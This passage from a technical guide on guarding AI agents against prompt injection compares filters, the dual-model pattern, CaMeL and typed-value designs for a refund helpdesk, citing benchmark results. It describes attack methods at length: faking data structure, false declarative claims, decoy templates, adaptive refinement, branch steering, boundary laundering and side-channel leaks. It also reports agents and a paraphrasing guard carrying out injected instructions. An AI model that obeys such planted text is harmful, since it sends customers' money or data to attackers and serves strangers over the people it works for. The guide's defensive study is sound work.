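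Wei and colleagues conclude that imperative wording triggers the model's defences and declarative wording bypasses them. Three cases with one model are weak evidence for such a general claim, especially as the alerts differed in what they claimed as well as in how they were worded. But their explanation is plausible: reporting discrepancies was part of the agent's job, so a false discrepancy looked like something it was supposed to report.

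If models resist commands but accept the same content phrased as a statement, a guard that rewrites its input can make a manipulated instruction more likely to work. Summaries are mostly statements, so a customer's "send the money to this account" may become "the customer's refund account is" followed by the number. This can happen even when the guard neither misses the instruction nor obeys it.

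Text that imitates the structure of data can do more harm than a false statement. Software often passes data to a model in a format such as JSON, which uses punctuation to separate named fields. In an e-mail record, the mail service fills in the sender, but the writer of the e-mail controls the body. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied body text that imitates the format around it. The software still holds one e-mail, but the model may read it as two, the second apparently from a colleague. In another version, a comment on a software project appeared to contain a second comment by the project's maintainer. Coding agents told to apply only the maintainer's fix ran the attacker's command.

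SQL injection works in a similar way, but a database misreads a value only if the attacker's punctuation is exactly right. Language models interpret punctuation less strictly, and Choi and colleagues found that they often treated it as real structure even when the software had escaped it (marked it as ordinary text) or the attacker had used the wrong characters. Escaping therefore stops programs from misreading the guard's quoted text, but it doesn't reliably stop the core model from doing so.

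The researchers tested six models: GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model answered simple questions about structured data, such as who wrote the first comment, and an attack succeeded if the model answered with the planted data. The researchers then used software to sanitise every field that an outsider could write, stripping out quotation marks, brackets and similar characters. The ranges below give the lowest and highest results among the six models.

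| | JSON data | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, no defence | 31.3–43.3% | 33.3–100% |
| Attack success rate, sanitised | 0–3.0% | 0–26.7% |
| Benign utility, no defence | 81.2–84.8% | 97.8–100% |
| Benign utility, sanitised | 67.9–72.3% | 67.2–80.6% |

Sanitising stopped most attacks, but it also broke web addresses, file paths and other legitimate text that the models needed. On web pages, benign utility fell by roughly 17 to 31 percentage points. Choi and colleagues call the defence impractical for this reason. A shop that needs only an order number and a short description of the fault might accept the loss.

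They also ran a full agent on GPT-5.2 through AgentDojo's tasks. It followed only 0.2% of 935 ordinary injected instructions but acted on false data in 49.1% of 108 attacks. Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta that detects injections, flagged none of the 108. The attackers in these tests knew the data format, and the models are about a year old, so the exact rates may not hold today. The gap between 0.2% and 49.1% matters more, because the same model had learned to resist injected instructions but not to check whether data was false.

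In the helpdesk, the customer might write that the card used for the order is closed and that refunds now go to a different account. The message contains no command, and it may be true. *SPILLWAY* (2026) describes a sanitiser that handles such messages without calling a model. If outside data contains a claim that a payee's account has changed, the sanitiser replaces the claim and the new account number with a placeholder. The rule is crude, since some customers really have closed their cards, but it works well if the shop sends those cases to a person.

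The best sign in the logs that the guard passed on a manipulated instruction is a tool call containing a value, such as an account or an address, that appears in the e-mail but not in the shop's own records. The shop can check for false structure by comparing message counts. If the mail software received one message but the guard's summary describes two, someone should read the original.

### What the core model loses without the original

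A core model that receives only sanitised input can't compare it with the original. Chen and colleagues tested a stack that paraphrased the user's request. When they kept the original beside the paraphrase, the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed rose from 32.5% to 40.0%. Attack success fell from 0.4% to zero, a difference of one attack in 240. The original in this test came from a trusted user, whereas in the helpdesk it comes from a stranger, so showing it to the core model carries a risk that the experiment didn't measure.

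The core model also can't notice odd phrasing in the original text. In the CLAWSAFETY comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the page itself and caught two of the three planted alerts. The page's status card contradicted one of those two. A guard's summary would probably have left out the card and smoothed the wording.

The core model also can't find out what the guard removed, because the response to any query about it would come from the same guard. A note that the guard deleted a sentence might make the core model more careful, but it doesn't show whether the sentence was an attack or the customer's actual request. In two of the stacks that Chen and colleagues tried to repair, passing on information about the deleted text did not help, because the values the agent needed were gone.

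One argument for hiding the original input from the core model is that the model can't obey an instruction it never receives. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, put a sanitising model between an agent and its tools, so that the agent read only cleaned results. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, attack success fell from 57.7% to zero. The share of tasks the agent completed fell from 83.0% to 74.1% without attacks, but rose from 50.0% to 69.2% under attack. The researchers consider the attacks in such benchmarks weak, so the zero is little evidence of protection against a determined attacker. The rise in completed tasks is still good evidence that an agent can do better without the original text when that text is hostile.

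Detail can also make an attack more convincing. Wei et al. replaced the names of colleagues in an agent's files with job titles but left the planted e-mails unchanged. In eight test cases, the agent then leaked 19 of 40 planted secrets instead of all 40, apparently because it could no longer match the sender to a name in its files.

The protection blindness offers depends on how often the core model would otherwise obey injected instructions. GPT-5.2 almost never did so in AgentDojo, so blindness could add little protection there. But in longer command-line tasks run by Nguyen and colleagues, attacks compromised the newer GPT-5.4 in 12.6% of runs, so resistance on one set of tasks evidently doesn't carry over to all others.

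Neither showing the core model the original input nor hiding it is enough to stop attacks that use false data. The GPT-5.2 agent that acted on false data in 49.1% of attacks could read the original. Choi and colleagues also tested the dual-model pattern, in which a quarantined model without tools extracted values for the main model. Hiding the original from the main model roughly halved the success rate, but 25.0% of attacks still succeeded because the quarantined model extracted the wrong values. The software can detect a false account number by checking the shop's own record of the account that paid, regardless of what the core model has read.

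Keeping the original from the core model makes most sense when that model can take actions that software can't fully check and the guard passes on only a few fixed values, such as an order number and a type of complaint. The core model then has little use for the customer's wording, and an attacker has few places to insert anything. Showing it the original makes more sense when the exact words decide the case, as in a conditional request or a legal complaint, and the core model can't pay or send anything by itself. It also makes more sense when the guard is much weaker than the core model, because the core model would otherwise have to rely on the guard's reading of the message.

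As built, the helpdesk has the drawbacks of hiding the original input from the model with the refund tool, but only part of the protection. The guard writes to that model in free prose, which can still carry manipulated instructions.

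## Choosing a filter: block, delete or rewrite

The helpdesk's guard rewrites each message in free prose. A guard can instead block the input or pass it unchanged to the core model, or it can delete parts and pass on the rest. The choice affects security, how much of the customer's meaning survives, what each message costs to process, and whether anyone can later work out what the guard did.

### Verdicts

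If a guard only gives a verdict, the core model reads any customer e-mail it lets through exactly as it arrived, and the log needs only the message, the score and the decision. The guard can also run on very little compute, because it doesn't have to write anything. Meta's classifier Prompt Guard 2 has 86 million parameters, roughly a hundredth as many as a small chat model.

The drawback is that every mistake affects the whole message. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues put a small detector in front of GPT-4o on AgentDojo, attack success fell from 57.7% to 8.0%, but benign utility also fell, from 83.0% to 41.5%. Wang and colleagues had worse results with two other detectors on the same benchmark. DataSentinel, a language model fine-tuned to detect injections, cut benign utility from 81.4% to 36.6%, and the best attack still succeeded 36.7% of the time. Prompt Guard 2 lowered benign utility only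 to 71.1%, but the best attack against it succeeded almost as often.

Long inputs make detection harder, because the injection is a smaller part of the text. In *PISanitizer*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on documents of several thousand tokens. DataSentinel flagged every document, clean or not. Prompt Guard raised no false alarms but missed 50% to 99% of the attacked documents, depending on the task type.

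These benchmarks count a task as failed if a false alarm stops the agent from finishing it. A shop can send a blocked e-mail to a member of staff, so a false alarm takes a few minutes of work. A detector's verdict is therefore more useful in a helpdesk than in these benchmarks, provided that the detector doesn't flag a large share of the e-mails.

### Deletion, and how software can check it

A guard that deletes suspicious passages keeps the rest of the message usable. Deletion is also easier to check than free rewriting. A correct deletion adds nothing, so ordinary software can check it against the original, whereas confirming that a two-line summary means the same as a four-paragraph complaint takes a person or another model.

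The check has to work on whole sentences. A looser version would accept any output that someone could produce by striking out characters from the original. Almost any short sentence passes that test if the e-mail is long enough, because the letters can come from anywhere in it. Striking out a single character also turns £190 into £19. A stricter procedure has four steps:

1. Software stores the original input and splits it into numbered sentences.
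2. The filter returns the numbers of the sentences to delete, and no other text.
3. Software deletes those sentences and joins the others in their original order.
4. Software logs the numbers beside the stored original, so that a reviewer can rebuild exactly what the core model received.

Some filters return text instead of numbers. Software can then compare their output with the original and reject it if any sentence is new, altered or out of order.

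Passing this check shows only that the filter added no words. A customer might write, "Please refund the kettle. Do this only if you have no replacement in stock." If the filter deletes the second sentence, every remaining word is the customer's own, but the request has changed. The remaining text may also still be unsafe, so it keeps trust label 0.

### Filters that write out a clean copy

DataFilter, by Wang and colleagues, reads the user's task alongside the untrusted data. It is meant to delete injections, but it does so by writing out the data again without them. The researchers first trained a version that didn't see the task. It stopped every attack in AgentDojo, but only by discarding every sentence that looked like an instruction, so they gave the final version the task as well.

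They built it by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on pairs of inputs and correct outputs:

1. They took about 19,000 examples from Alpaca, a public dataset in which each of these examples has an instruction and some accompanying text. The instruction served as the trusted task and the text as the untrusted data.
2. They included every example once without an attack. The correct output was the same text, which taught the filter to leave clean data alone.
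3. They made three attacked versions of each example by inserting an instruction from another example. One version added the instruction bare, one put an order to ignore earlier instructions before it, and one put a fake answer before it, so that the original task seemed finished. The correct output was the text without the insertion.
4. They varied the position of the attack, placing it at the start in 20% of cases, at the end in 20% and at a random point in the rest.
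5. They shortened or removed the legitimate text in 35% of the attacked versions, because early filters tended to delete an injection and then invent an ending for the text. These examples taught the filter to stop where the text stopped.

Training then adjusted the filter to minimise

loss = −log p(clean text | task, attacked text)

which makes the correct copy as probable as possible. When the data arrives as JSON, software passes each field through the filter separately and rebuilds the structure afterwards, so that the filter can't break the format.

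Across three benchmarks, DataFilter reduced the average attack success rate from over 40% to about 2%, counting only the most successful attack on each benchmark. Utility fell by about 1%. The filter would add an estimated 3.7% to the cost of an agent running on GPT-5.1 and 4.0% to its running time.

The DataFilter paper excludes optimisation-based attacks, in which software searches for a string of tokens that works against a particular model, on the grounds that they are harder to mount against the closed commercial models DataFilter is mainly meant to protect. This is only partly reassuring, because an attacker can download DataFilter itself and practise on it, even if the core model is closed.

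The Sanitizer, built by Bhagwatkar and colleagues, also writes a clean copy but needs no training. An ordinary model receives the user's task and the result of a tool call, and is prompted to remove any injection unrelated to the task and keep the format. It returns three fields: its reasoning, a yes-or-no answer on whether the text was safe, and the sanitised text. The agent receives only the sanitised text.

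On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the Sanitizer stopped every attack but lowered benign utility by nine percentage points, to 74%. Benign utility is 67.7% in a more detailed table in the same paper, so the loss may be larger. The researchers found nine tasks that the agent repeatedly failed only when the Sanitizer was on. The Sanitizer had removed something the agent needed in two of these tasks, while in the other seven the information was still there and the agent made a mistake.

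Writing out a copy is also expensive. The Sanitizer set-up used 2.67 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent, and providers usually charge more for output than for input. In the helpdesk, the guard would have to reproduce every quoted reply and legal footer it classified as harmless.

The same researchers built a companion, the Minimizer, mainly to stop data theft. Before an agent's tool call runs, it removes any information the tool doesn't need. Used alone, it reduced attack success to 18.2% and benign utility to 70.0%. The Sanitizer had already cut attack success to zero in this test, so adding the Minimizer brought no measurable security gain, and it lowered benign utility to 58.4%. The Minimizer would do little about the £190 refund, since a refund call needs an account number. It might help keep one customer's address out of a reply to another.

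### Filters that mark text for removal

PromptArmor, a defence from 2025, prompts a general-purpose model to check a text for an injection and quote any it finds. Software then searches for the quoted passage, allowing for small differences, and deletes it. On the three benchmarks used for DataFilter, attacks succeeded an average of 5.9% of the time against a version of PromptArmor that Wang and colleagues rebuilt from the published description.

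PromptArmor did much worse when Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked it and the Sanitizer in three stages, moving to the next stage only if the previous one failed. They used AgentDojo's Slack tasks, in which an agent reads and sends workplace messages. The table shows how many percentage points each stage added to the attack success rate.

| Stage | Attack | PromptArmor | Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|---|
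| 1 | AgentDojo's existing attack | 8.0 | 0 |
| 2 | Seven templates that disguise the injection as harmless metadata, sometimes beside an obvious decoy | 64.0 | 12.5 |
| 3 | A model that knows the defence and refines the attack over ten rounds of feedback | 3.5 | 17.5 |
| Total | | 75.5% | 30.0% |

PromptArmor deletes only the text its model quotes, so the real injection stays if the model quotes only the decoy or finds nothing. The Sanitizer has to write out every sentence it passes on, so an irrelevant sentence may drop out even if the model never identifies it as an attack. Bhagwatkar and colleagues similarly argue that regenerating the text and explaining each removal makes the Sanitizer less dependent on surface signs of an attack.

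Differences between the prompts may also contribute to the gap. The Sanitizer's prompt includes the user's task, while the detection question in Wang and colleagues' version of PromptArmor doesn't mention it. Without the task, a model has to judge whether a passage looks like an attack in general, and the disguises are designed to mislead that judgment. The three-stage test can't separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the method.

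An attack success rate of 30% is far too high for a filter that protects payments, especially as a stranger can keep sending e-mails. DataFilter did no better in a tougher test by Wang and colleagues. Handwritten attacks designed to mislead the filter succeeded at most 1% of the time, but when a frontier model repeatedly refined the attacks on AgentDojo, they succeeded 83% of the time against DataFilter, 93% against PromptArmor and 100% with no defence. Some of the successful injections were worded as a necessary step in the user's task. The sentence about the £190 would already look like such a step, because a refund request naturally includes an account number.

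Two newer filters mark text for removal without prompting a model to assess it. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (Datta, Umble and colleagues, 2026) introduces SONAR, which uses a natural language inference model. Such a model takes two sentences and estimates the probability that the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. It can't carry out an injected instruction because it outputs only these probabilities.

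SONAR compares each sentence of the untrusted text with the trusted task in both directions. One score, *a*, is the probability that the task implies the sentence minus the probability that the task contradicts it. The other, *c*, is the probability that the sentence contradicts the task. SONAR combines them into a suspicion score

*q* = z(*c*) + z(−*a*)

where z is the number of standard deviations from the average for that document. SONAR marks sentences whose *q* is unusually high, and any that read like commands. It then extends the marking to neighbouring sentences that conflict with the task or are closely connected to a marked sentence. Finally it deletes the marked sentences and joins the rest in order, so software can check the result exactly.

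With Llama 3 8B as the core model, no attack type on the AlpacaFarm benchmark succeeded more than 2% of the time. The researchers also tuned attacks to lower SONAR's contradiction score, repeated the injection and split it up among harmless sentences, but no variant succeeded more than 2.4% of the time. Attacks succeeded more often on coding tasks from another benchmark, at 15.0%. SONAR was also faster than DataFilter, averaging between 0.04 and 0.33 seconds per prompt compared with 0.54 to 0.67 seconds.

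SONAR always removes at least one sentence, even from a clean document, and never removes all of them. Datta and colleagues found that this lowered performance on clean inputs by only 4.3 percentage points. But they mostly measured whether the core model did the right task, and deliberately not whether its answer was correct, so they could have missed errors caused by deleting a fact. The rule suits long documents better than customer e-mails. A two-sentence complaint would lose one of its sentences, and a one-sentence e-mail would always get through, even if that sentence was an attack.

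PISanitizer, the filter by Geng and colleagues, tries to make a model follow the injection, whereas most defences try to prevent this. It gives the untrusted text to a small model, tells it to follow any instructions in the text, and has it generate a single token. The filter then examines the model's attention weights, which determine how much each input token influences the next output token. It looks for runs of tokens with unusually high weights, deletes the strongest run if it exceeds a threshold, and repeats the process up to five times. The attacker faces a trade-off, because a more effective injection should also attract more attention and be easier to find.

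The filter works well on long documents. The table compares it with two other filters on six types of task. All the tests used Llama-3.1-8B as the core model and an attack that combined several standard tricks.

| Defence | Attack success rate across the six task types |
|---|---|
| None | 27–97% |
| PromptArmor | 24–75% |
| DataFilter | 0–30% |
| PISanitizer | 0–1% |

DataFilter also damaged clean documents in this test. On a task of finding the right passage among thirty, it reduced the core model's score from 1.0 to 0.33. PISanitizer removed less than one token per clean document on average and took about 1.8 seconds to process a long input. In six adaptive tests, no more than 4% of attacks succeeded against it. With GPT-5 as the core model, it reduced attack success on code completion from 68% to zero.

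The adaptive-attack results for SONAR and PISanitizer are weaker evidence than they look, because the designers of each filter also designed the attacks on it. A more serious problem for the helpdesk is that PISanitizer assumes legitimate data generally contains no instructions. A customer's request for a refund is an instruction, so a filter that looks for text a model would obey might delete it. PISanitizer would probably also miss a false statement that a card has closed, since the statement contains nothing to obey.

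### Paraphrasing

A paraphrasing guard rewrites the whole input in new words, whether or not it suspects an attack. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's test of this defence on its Gemini models. In the test scenario, a user asks Gemini to summarise an e-mail that contains an instruction to send the user's passport number to the attacker. A second model paraphrases the e-mail before Gemini reads it. The researchers used three automated methods to write the attacks, which they tuned against a model without the paraphrasing step.

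| Attack method | Gemini 1.5 Flash, no defence | Flash, paraphrased | Gemini 1.5 Pro, no defence | Pro, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search, which adds a string of random tokens | 84.4% | 0% | 99.4% | 0.8% |
| Actor Critic, which writes natural language | 97.6% | 1% | 98.2% | 0% |
| TAP, which also writes natural language | 82.4% | 40% | 87.8% | 36.4% |

Paraphrasing removed the random strings, since a paraphrase preserves meaning and the strings had none. TAP's attacks survived more often, presumably because they depended on their meaning. But Actor Critic's attacks are also in natural language and almost never succeeded, so some plain-language attacks evidently depend on exact wording too. Paraphrasing didn't reduce the quality of summaries of ordinary e-mails.

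These results did not carry over to the next generation of models. On Gemini 2.0, Shi and colleagues found that three of four defences that altered the prompt, including paraphrasing, were "only marginally successful" against attacks that, again, took no account of the defence. The fourth, a warning placed after the retrieved text, did much better. Nguyen and colleagues' mixed results with paraphrasing in 2026 also suggest that its effect depends on the model.

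A low attack success rate can also hide a failure in the guard. Paraphrasing did well in the AlpacaFarm tests by Datta and colleagues, but when they inspected the outputs, they found that the paraphrasing model had carried out the injected task in 82.7% of cases. The core model looked safe because the instruction had already been carried out. This does little harm if the task is to print a phrase and the paraphrasing model has no tools. In the helpdesk, however, it could pass a false approval to the core model.

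The security tests of DataFilter, the Sanitizer, PISanitizer and SONAR all used core models from 2025 or earlier. SONAR's tests are from 2026, but they used Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 models. Newer core models probably resist simple injections better without help, so a filter may now prevent fewer attacks than it did in these tests while still damaging some ordinary messages. A builder should measure both effects on the core model that the pipeline will use.

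### Which filter to use

| What the guard hands on | Main security weakness | Risk to meaning | Cost | What software can check | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A verdict | A missed attack arrives intact | None if the message passes; a false alarm loses all of it | Lowest | That the core model received the exact original | Services whose staff can read blocked messages |
| The original with marked parts deleted | Attacks that look relevant to the task | Lost facts or conditions | Low to moderate | Every remaining word and its place in the original | Long reference documents that should contain no instructions |
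| A clean copy written by a model | Attacks that look relevant; the guard may obey the text | Lost facts or conditions, invented endings | Moderate to high, since the guard writes out the whole text | Whether each sentence matches the original | Agents with a trusted user's task and a stranger's data |
| Free rewriting | The attack's meaning survives, or the guard carries it out | Any change is possible | Moderate, with savings if the core model reads a short summary | Only specific values, such as amounts | Core models that can't take harmful actions |

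The helpdesk currently uses free rewriting in front of a model that can pay refunds, which is the worst match in the table. Deletion isn't a good match either, because the customer's e-mail is both the task and the data. The shop could supply a fixed task, such as "describe the customer's problem and what the customer wants", but a request to pay a different account also fits that description.

A filter that returns a verdict suits the shop better, with suspicious e-mails going to staff. For e-mails that pass, the refund should depend on a few typed values, such as an order number, and the payment software still has to check the account. If the shop wants to hide personal details from an outside provider, it should do that separately, because the Sanitizer is prompted not to remove personal information and a filter with two purposes is harder to test.

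### Settings to fix in advance

Any filter needs a rule for failures. If the guard crashes, times out, returns nothing or returns text in the wrong format, the software should hold the message for a person. It should never send the original input to the core model, because an attacker could then bypass the guard by making it fail, perhaps with an extremely long e-mail. One retry is reasonable. The filters above usually take less than two seconds, so a ten-second limit would catch most real failures without delaying many ordinary messages, and customers don't expect an e-mail reply within seconds.

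The builder also has to decide who sees what the guard removed. The log should contain the full deleted text and its position, so that staff can find false alarms and restore what a customer wrote. The core model should receive at most a fixed notice from the software, such as "2 sentences removed". It should not receive the deleted text or the guard's reasons, because the guard may repeat part of an attack in its explanation. With the Sanitizer, the reasoning field should therefore go only to the log. If the filter removes more than a set share of a message, the software should hold the whole message.

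Finally, the builder should state whether the guard may add words. A deleting filter may not, and the software should enforce this by comparing the output's sentences with the input's, even if the filter's training or prompt already discourages additions. A guard that rewrites has to add words, but the software can check every output for new numbers and for status words such as "approved" before the core model reads it, instead of only in the logs afterwards. If an output fails either check, the message should go to a person rather than back to the guard, which the same e-mail could mislead again.

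## Passing typed values and references instead of text

Filters that delete or rewrite text may still pass a stranger's words to the core model. A stricter approach makes the core model a privileged model, which can use tools but never reads untrusted text. The guard becomes a quarantined model, which reads the text but has no tools or private data. The quarantined model may pass only two things to the privileged model: a value of a fixed type, such as a number or a choice from a list, or a reference to a value that the privileged model can't see.

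### Variable names instead of contents

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed this split and added a third component, the controller, which is ordinary software. The controller stores each piece of untrusted text under a variable name and gives the privileged model only that name. When the privileged model calls a tool, the controller replaces the name with the stored text.

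Willison assumed that the privileged model takes its instructions from a trusted user. The helpdesk has no such user, because the customer making the request is the stranger. The shop therefore has to supply the request itself, as a fixed sentence asking the model to resolve the case. The complaint with the £190 instruction then takes this path:

1. The controller stores the e-mail as `$EMAIL` and gives the privileged model the shop's fixed sentence and that name.
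2. The privileged model asks what kind of request `$EMAIL` contains: refund, replacement, question or other. The quarantined model reads the e-mail and answers "refund". The controller checks that the answer is one of the four and passes it on.
3. The privileged model asks for the order number, the amount and the account. The quarantined model extracts them, and the controller stores them as `$ORDER`, `$AMOUNT` and `$ACCOUNT`. It tells the privileged model only that they exist.
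4. The privileged model requests a refund of `$AMOUNT` for `$ORDER` to `$ACCOUNT`.
5. The controller fills in the contents and hands the call to the payment software.

Step 2 uses the one exception Willison allows. The privileged model may receive an answer from the quarantined model if software can verify it, for example by checking that it is a label from a fixed set. The privileged model must refer to all other quarantined output only by a variable name, even after further models have processed that output, because an injection can survive a chain of models.

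The £190 still goes to the wrong account, even though the privileged model now receives none of the customer's text. The quarantined model's output was correct, since the e-mail did name that account.

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind described a flaw in the dual-model pattern. Willison (2025) reproduces their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can write in the notes can't add a step to the assistant's plan, but can change the address and so receive the document. The pattern protects the control flow (which tools run and in what order) but not the data flow (the values passed to those tools).

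### CaMeL: a plan written as code

The DeepMind researchers' own design, CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), adds checks on those values. It works in four steps:

1. The privileged model receives only the trusted request and writes a plan for it, as a program in a restricted version of Python. The program can call tools and can send questions to a quarantined model.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and records which earlier values each new value came from.
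3. The interpreter attaches capabilities to every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes a later variant, these record the value's sources and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a short function that receives the call, its arguments and their capabilities, and returns "allow" or "deny".

For the helpdesk, the plan might look like this:

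```
order_no = ask_quarantined("Which order is this about?", email, type=int)
account  = ask_quarantined("Where should the refund go?", email, type=str)
order    = look_up_order(order_no)
refund(order, amount=order.price, account=account)
```

The interpreter records that `account` came from the e-mail, so a policy on the refund tool can block the call. A policy that required every argument to come only from trusted sources would block all refunds, because even the order record depends on a number from the e-mail. The policy should instead compare `account` with the account that paid.

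Even with CaMeL, the shop has to write this check, which the payment software needs anyway. CaMeL ensures that the check runs before every refund and that nothing in the e-mail can add a tool call that the plan doesn't contain.

The design also protects privacy. Extracting an order number is easier than writing a program, so a small model on the shop's own machines can do it, and the provider of the privileged model never sees the e-mail.

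All of this depends on the plan coming from a trusted request. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists trust in the initial prompt as one of three gaps in the design, along with manipulated output and side channels (indirect signs, such as timing, that reveal private data). If a developer gave the customer's e-mail to the privileged model as the request, the customer could control the plan.

### How well CaMeL works

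*SecureClaw* (2026) reports results for CaMeL on all of AgentDojo's tasks. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (29.9%). SecureClaw, a competing defence, completed 59. SecureClaw's developers ran the comparison and had to adapt CaMeL's code to their set-up, which may have lowered CaMeL's score.

The policies account for part of the loss. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching them on halved CaMeL's utility on AgentDojo's banking tasks. That is a bad sign for a refund system, which would rely on the policies to catch a false account number.

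Garby and colleagues also found two ways for private data to escape CaMeL's tracking. First, a value can reveal a secret by staying the same, for example if a plan changes it only when a customer's balance is low. CaMeL raises the value's label only when the line that changes it runs, so the unchanged value looks public. Second, the software around the interpreter restarts a plan after a failure. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal all of it. The researchers built a programming language for agents, with computer-checked proofs that labels follow the data. An agent written in it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs on the banking tasks, and completed about as many ordinary tasks as CaMeL running without policies.

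A pipeline with several models has another weak point. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each running on GPT-5.2 and protected by CaMeL. One agent, the orchestrator, had to get data on job applicants from the database agent and have the notification agent send a summary to a colleague. The researchers planted an instruction in the database.

The first two agents kept to their plans, but the orchestrator's plan pasted the summary into the sentence it sent to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole sentence as its trusted request and wrote a plan that also e-mailed the data to an outsider. The researchers call this "boundary laundering".

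Multi-CaMeL gives each call between agents two channels. One carries the instruction, which the receiving agent's privileged model reads, and the other carries variables, which that model can use but not read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and variables keep their labels when they pass to the next agent.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on their multi-agent adaptation of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks per model. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the two channels. All the attacks that succeeded with CaMeL in each agent were cases of boundary laundering.

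The older models account for most of the improvement. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might still work on GPT-5.5. They ran every test without policies, so the results cover only attacks on the control flow. In the helpdesk, a false account number would have got through.

### Typed values

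Variable names are too restrictive when the privileged model has to make a decision based on the text. An agent that fixes software bugs can't do much with a bug report it can refer to but not read. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets the quarantined model pass on four types of values, or short lists of them: integers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values, and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance. The privileged model can still refer to free text only by a variable name. FIDES, a system that tracks labels through an agent, has a similar exception for true-or-false values and fixed choices.

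The researchers built three agents this way and compared each with an unprotected version.

| Agent and model | What the privileged model receives | Utility, unprotected → protected | Attack success rate, unprotected → protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping, GPT-4o | The number of reviews and the median of two scores from 0 to 10, for support and relevance | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Meeting scheduling, GPT-4o | Suggested times from a fixed list of slots | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0% |
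| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | Type of bug, size of the fix, file and line numbers | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, because the attacks were written instructions and the protected agents had no field that could hold one. The utility figures are more informative. The first two agents lost no utility, because a product's reviews reduce to a few scores and an e-mail about a meeting to a few times. But a bug report often explains the problem in ways that a category and a line number can't convey.

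The bug-fixing agent recovers some of the lost information in two steps. A planning model that has seen only the typed values writes three possible plans. A quarantined model that has read the bug report then compares them and returns only the number of the best one. The report influences which plan the agent follows, but no text from it reaches the privileged model. The same method would work elsewhere, such as in a helpdesk where a quarantined model chooses among standard replies written by staff.

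### How much a typed field can carry

A field with *n* possible values carries at most log₂(*n*) bits, so a field with four choices carries at most 2 bits and twenty such fields carry at most 40. A letter of the alphabet takes about 4.7 bits, so an attacker who controlled all twenty fields could encode about eight letters. That is too short to request a payment to a particular account, and the privileged model would also have to decode the letters from a series of ordinary-looking choices.

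The same calculation works for the helpdesk.

| Field | Possible values | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Type of request | 4 | 2 bits |
| Order number, six digits | 1,000,000 | 19.9 bits |
| Amount in pence, up to £200 | 20,000 | 14.3 bits |
| Refund to the account that paid? | 2 | 1 bit |
| UK sort code and account number, 14 digits | 100 trillion | 46.5 bits |

The first four fields together carry about 37 bits, less than the bank details alone. The bank details would pass a type check because they consist only of digits, but they are all a thief needs. The shop should replace that field with a yes-or-no field for whether the refund should go to the account that paid. If the answer is no, the case goes to a person, who can get the new details from the customer.

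Limiting a value to a few bits keeps it from carrying written commands, but it can still lead to a bad decision. A single wrong bit can switch "refund" to "question", and that choice determines whether the shop considers a payment at all.

Every number also needs a range, because an integer with no upper limit can carry any amount of information. So can a list of unlimited length, which is why Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists.

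### What can still go wrong

An e-mail can still cause the quarantined model to return the wrong order number or request type. Jacob and colleagues exclude such deception from their definition of an attack, but the attacks that got past the dual-model pattern in tests by Choi and colleagues used it.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, found the same problem in agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Their privileged model writes a plan with many branches before it has any information about the screen. One branch might click on a cookie notice if one appears. The researchers disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent clicked on it. They call this "branch steering", because the attacker can't add an action but can choose among those in the plan. They tried two defences, comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying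 code and asking a second model, and got past both.

The shop is better off than an agent that relies on screenshots, because it can compare most values with its own records. It can confirm that the order exists, the sender's address matches the order, and the amount doesn't exceed the price. It can't check whether the kettle arrived broken. But a customer could also lie about that to a human employee, so the shop can use its ordinary precautions against fraud, such as a limit on refunds per customer.

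Fixed fields will sometimes leave out something that matters, and a developer may respond by adding a text field called "summary" or "notes". The data still passes the type check because text is a valid type, but the customer can again send text to the privileged model.

A length limit doesn't solve this. For agents that read external software documentation, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) suggests passing on only a strict technical description, with names of at most 30 characters. Willison (2025), in a post on the paper, doubts that this is safe, because a name that short can still be worded as a command. Thirty characters drawn from letters, digits and the underscore can carry about 156 bits, nearly four times as much as the twenty fields above.

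Untrusted text can also reach the privileged model through storage. In the scheduling agent by Jacob and colleagues, a meeting's description stays hidden behind a variable name until software writes it into the user's calendar. The privileged model can read the calendar, so if it opens that entry while arranging a later meeting, it could read whatever the first correspondent wrote. The helpdesk has the same weakness in its delivery notes, so the privileged model should receive order records without them.

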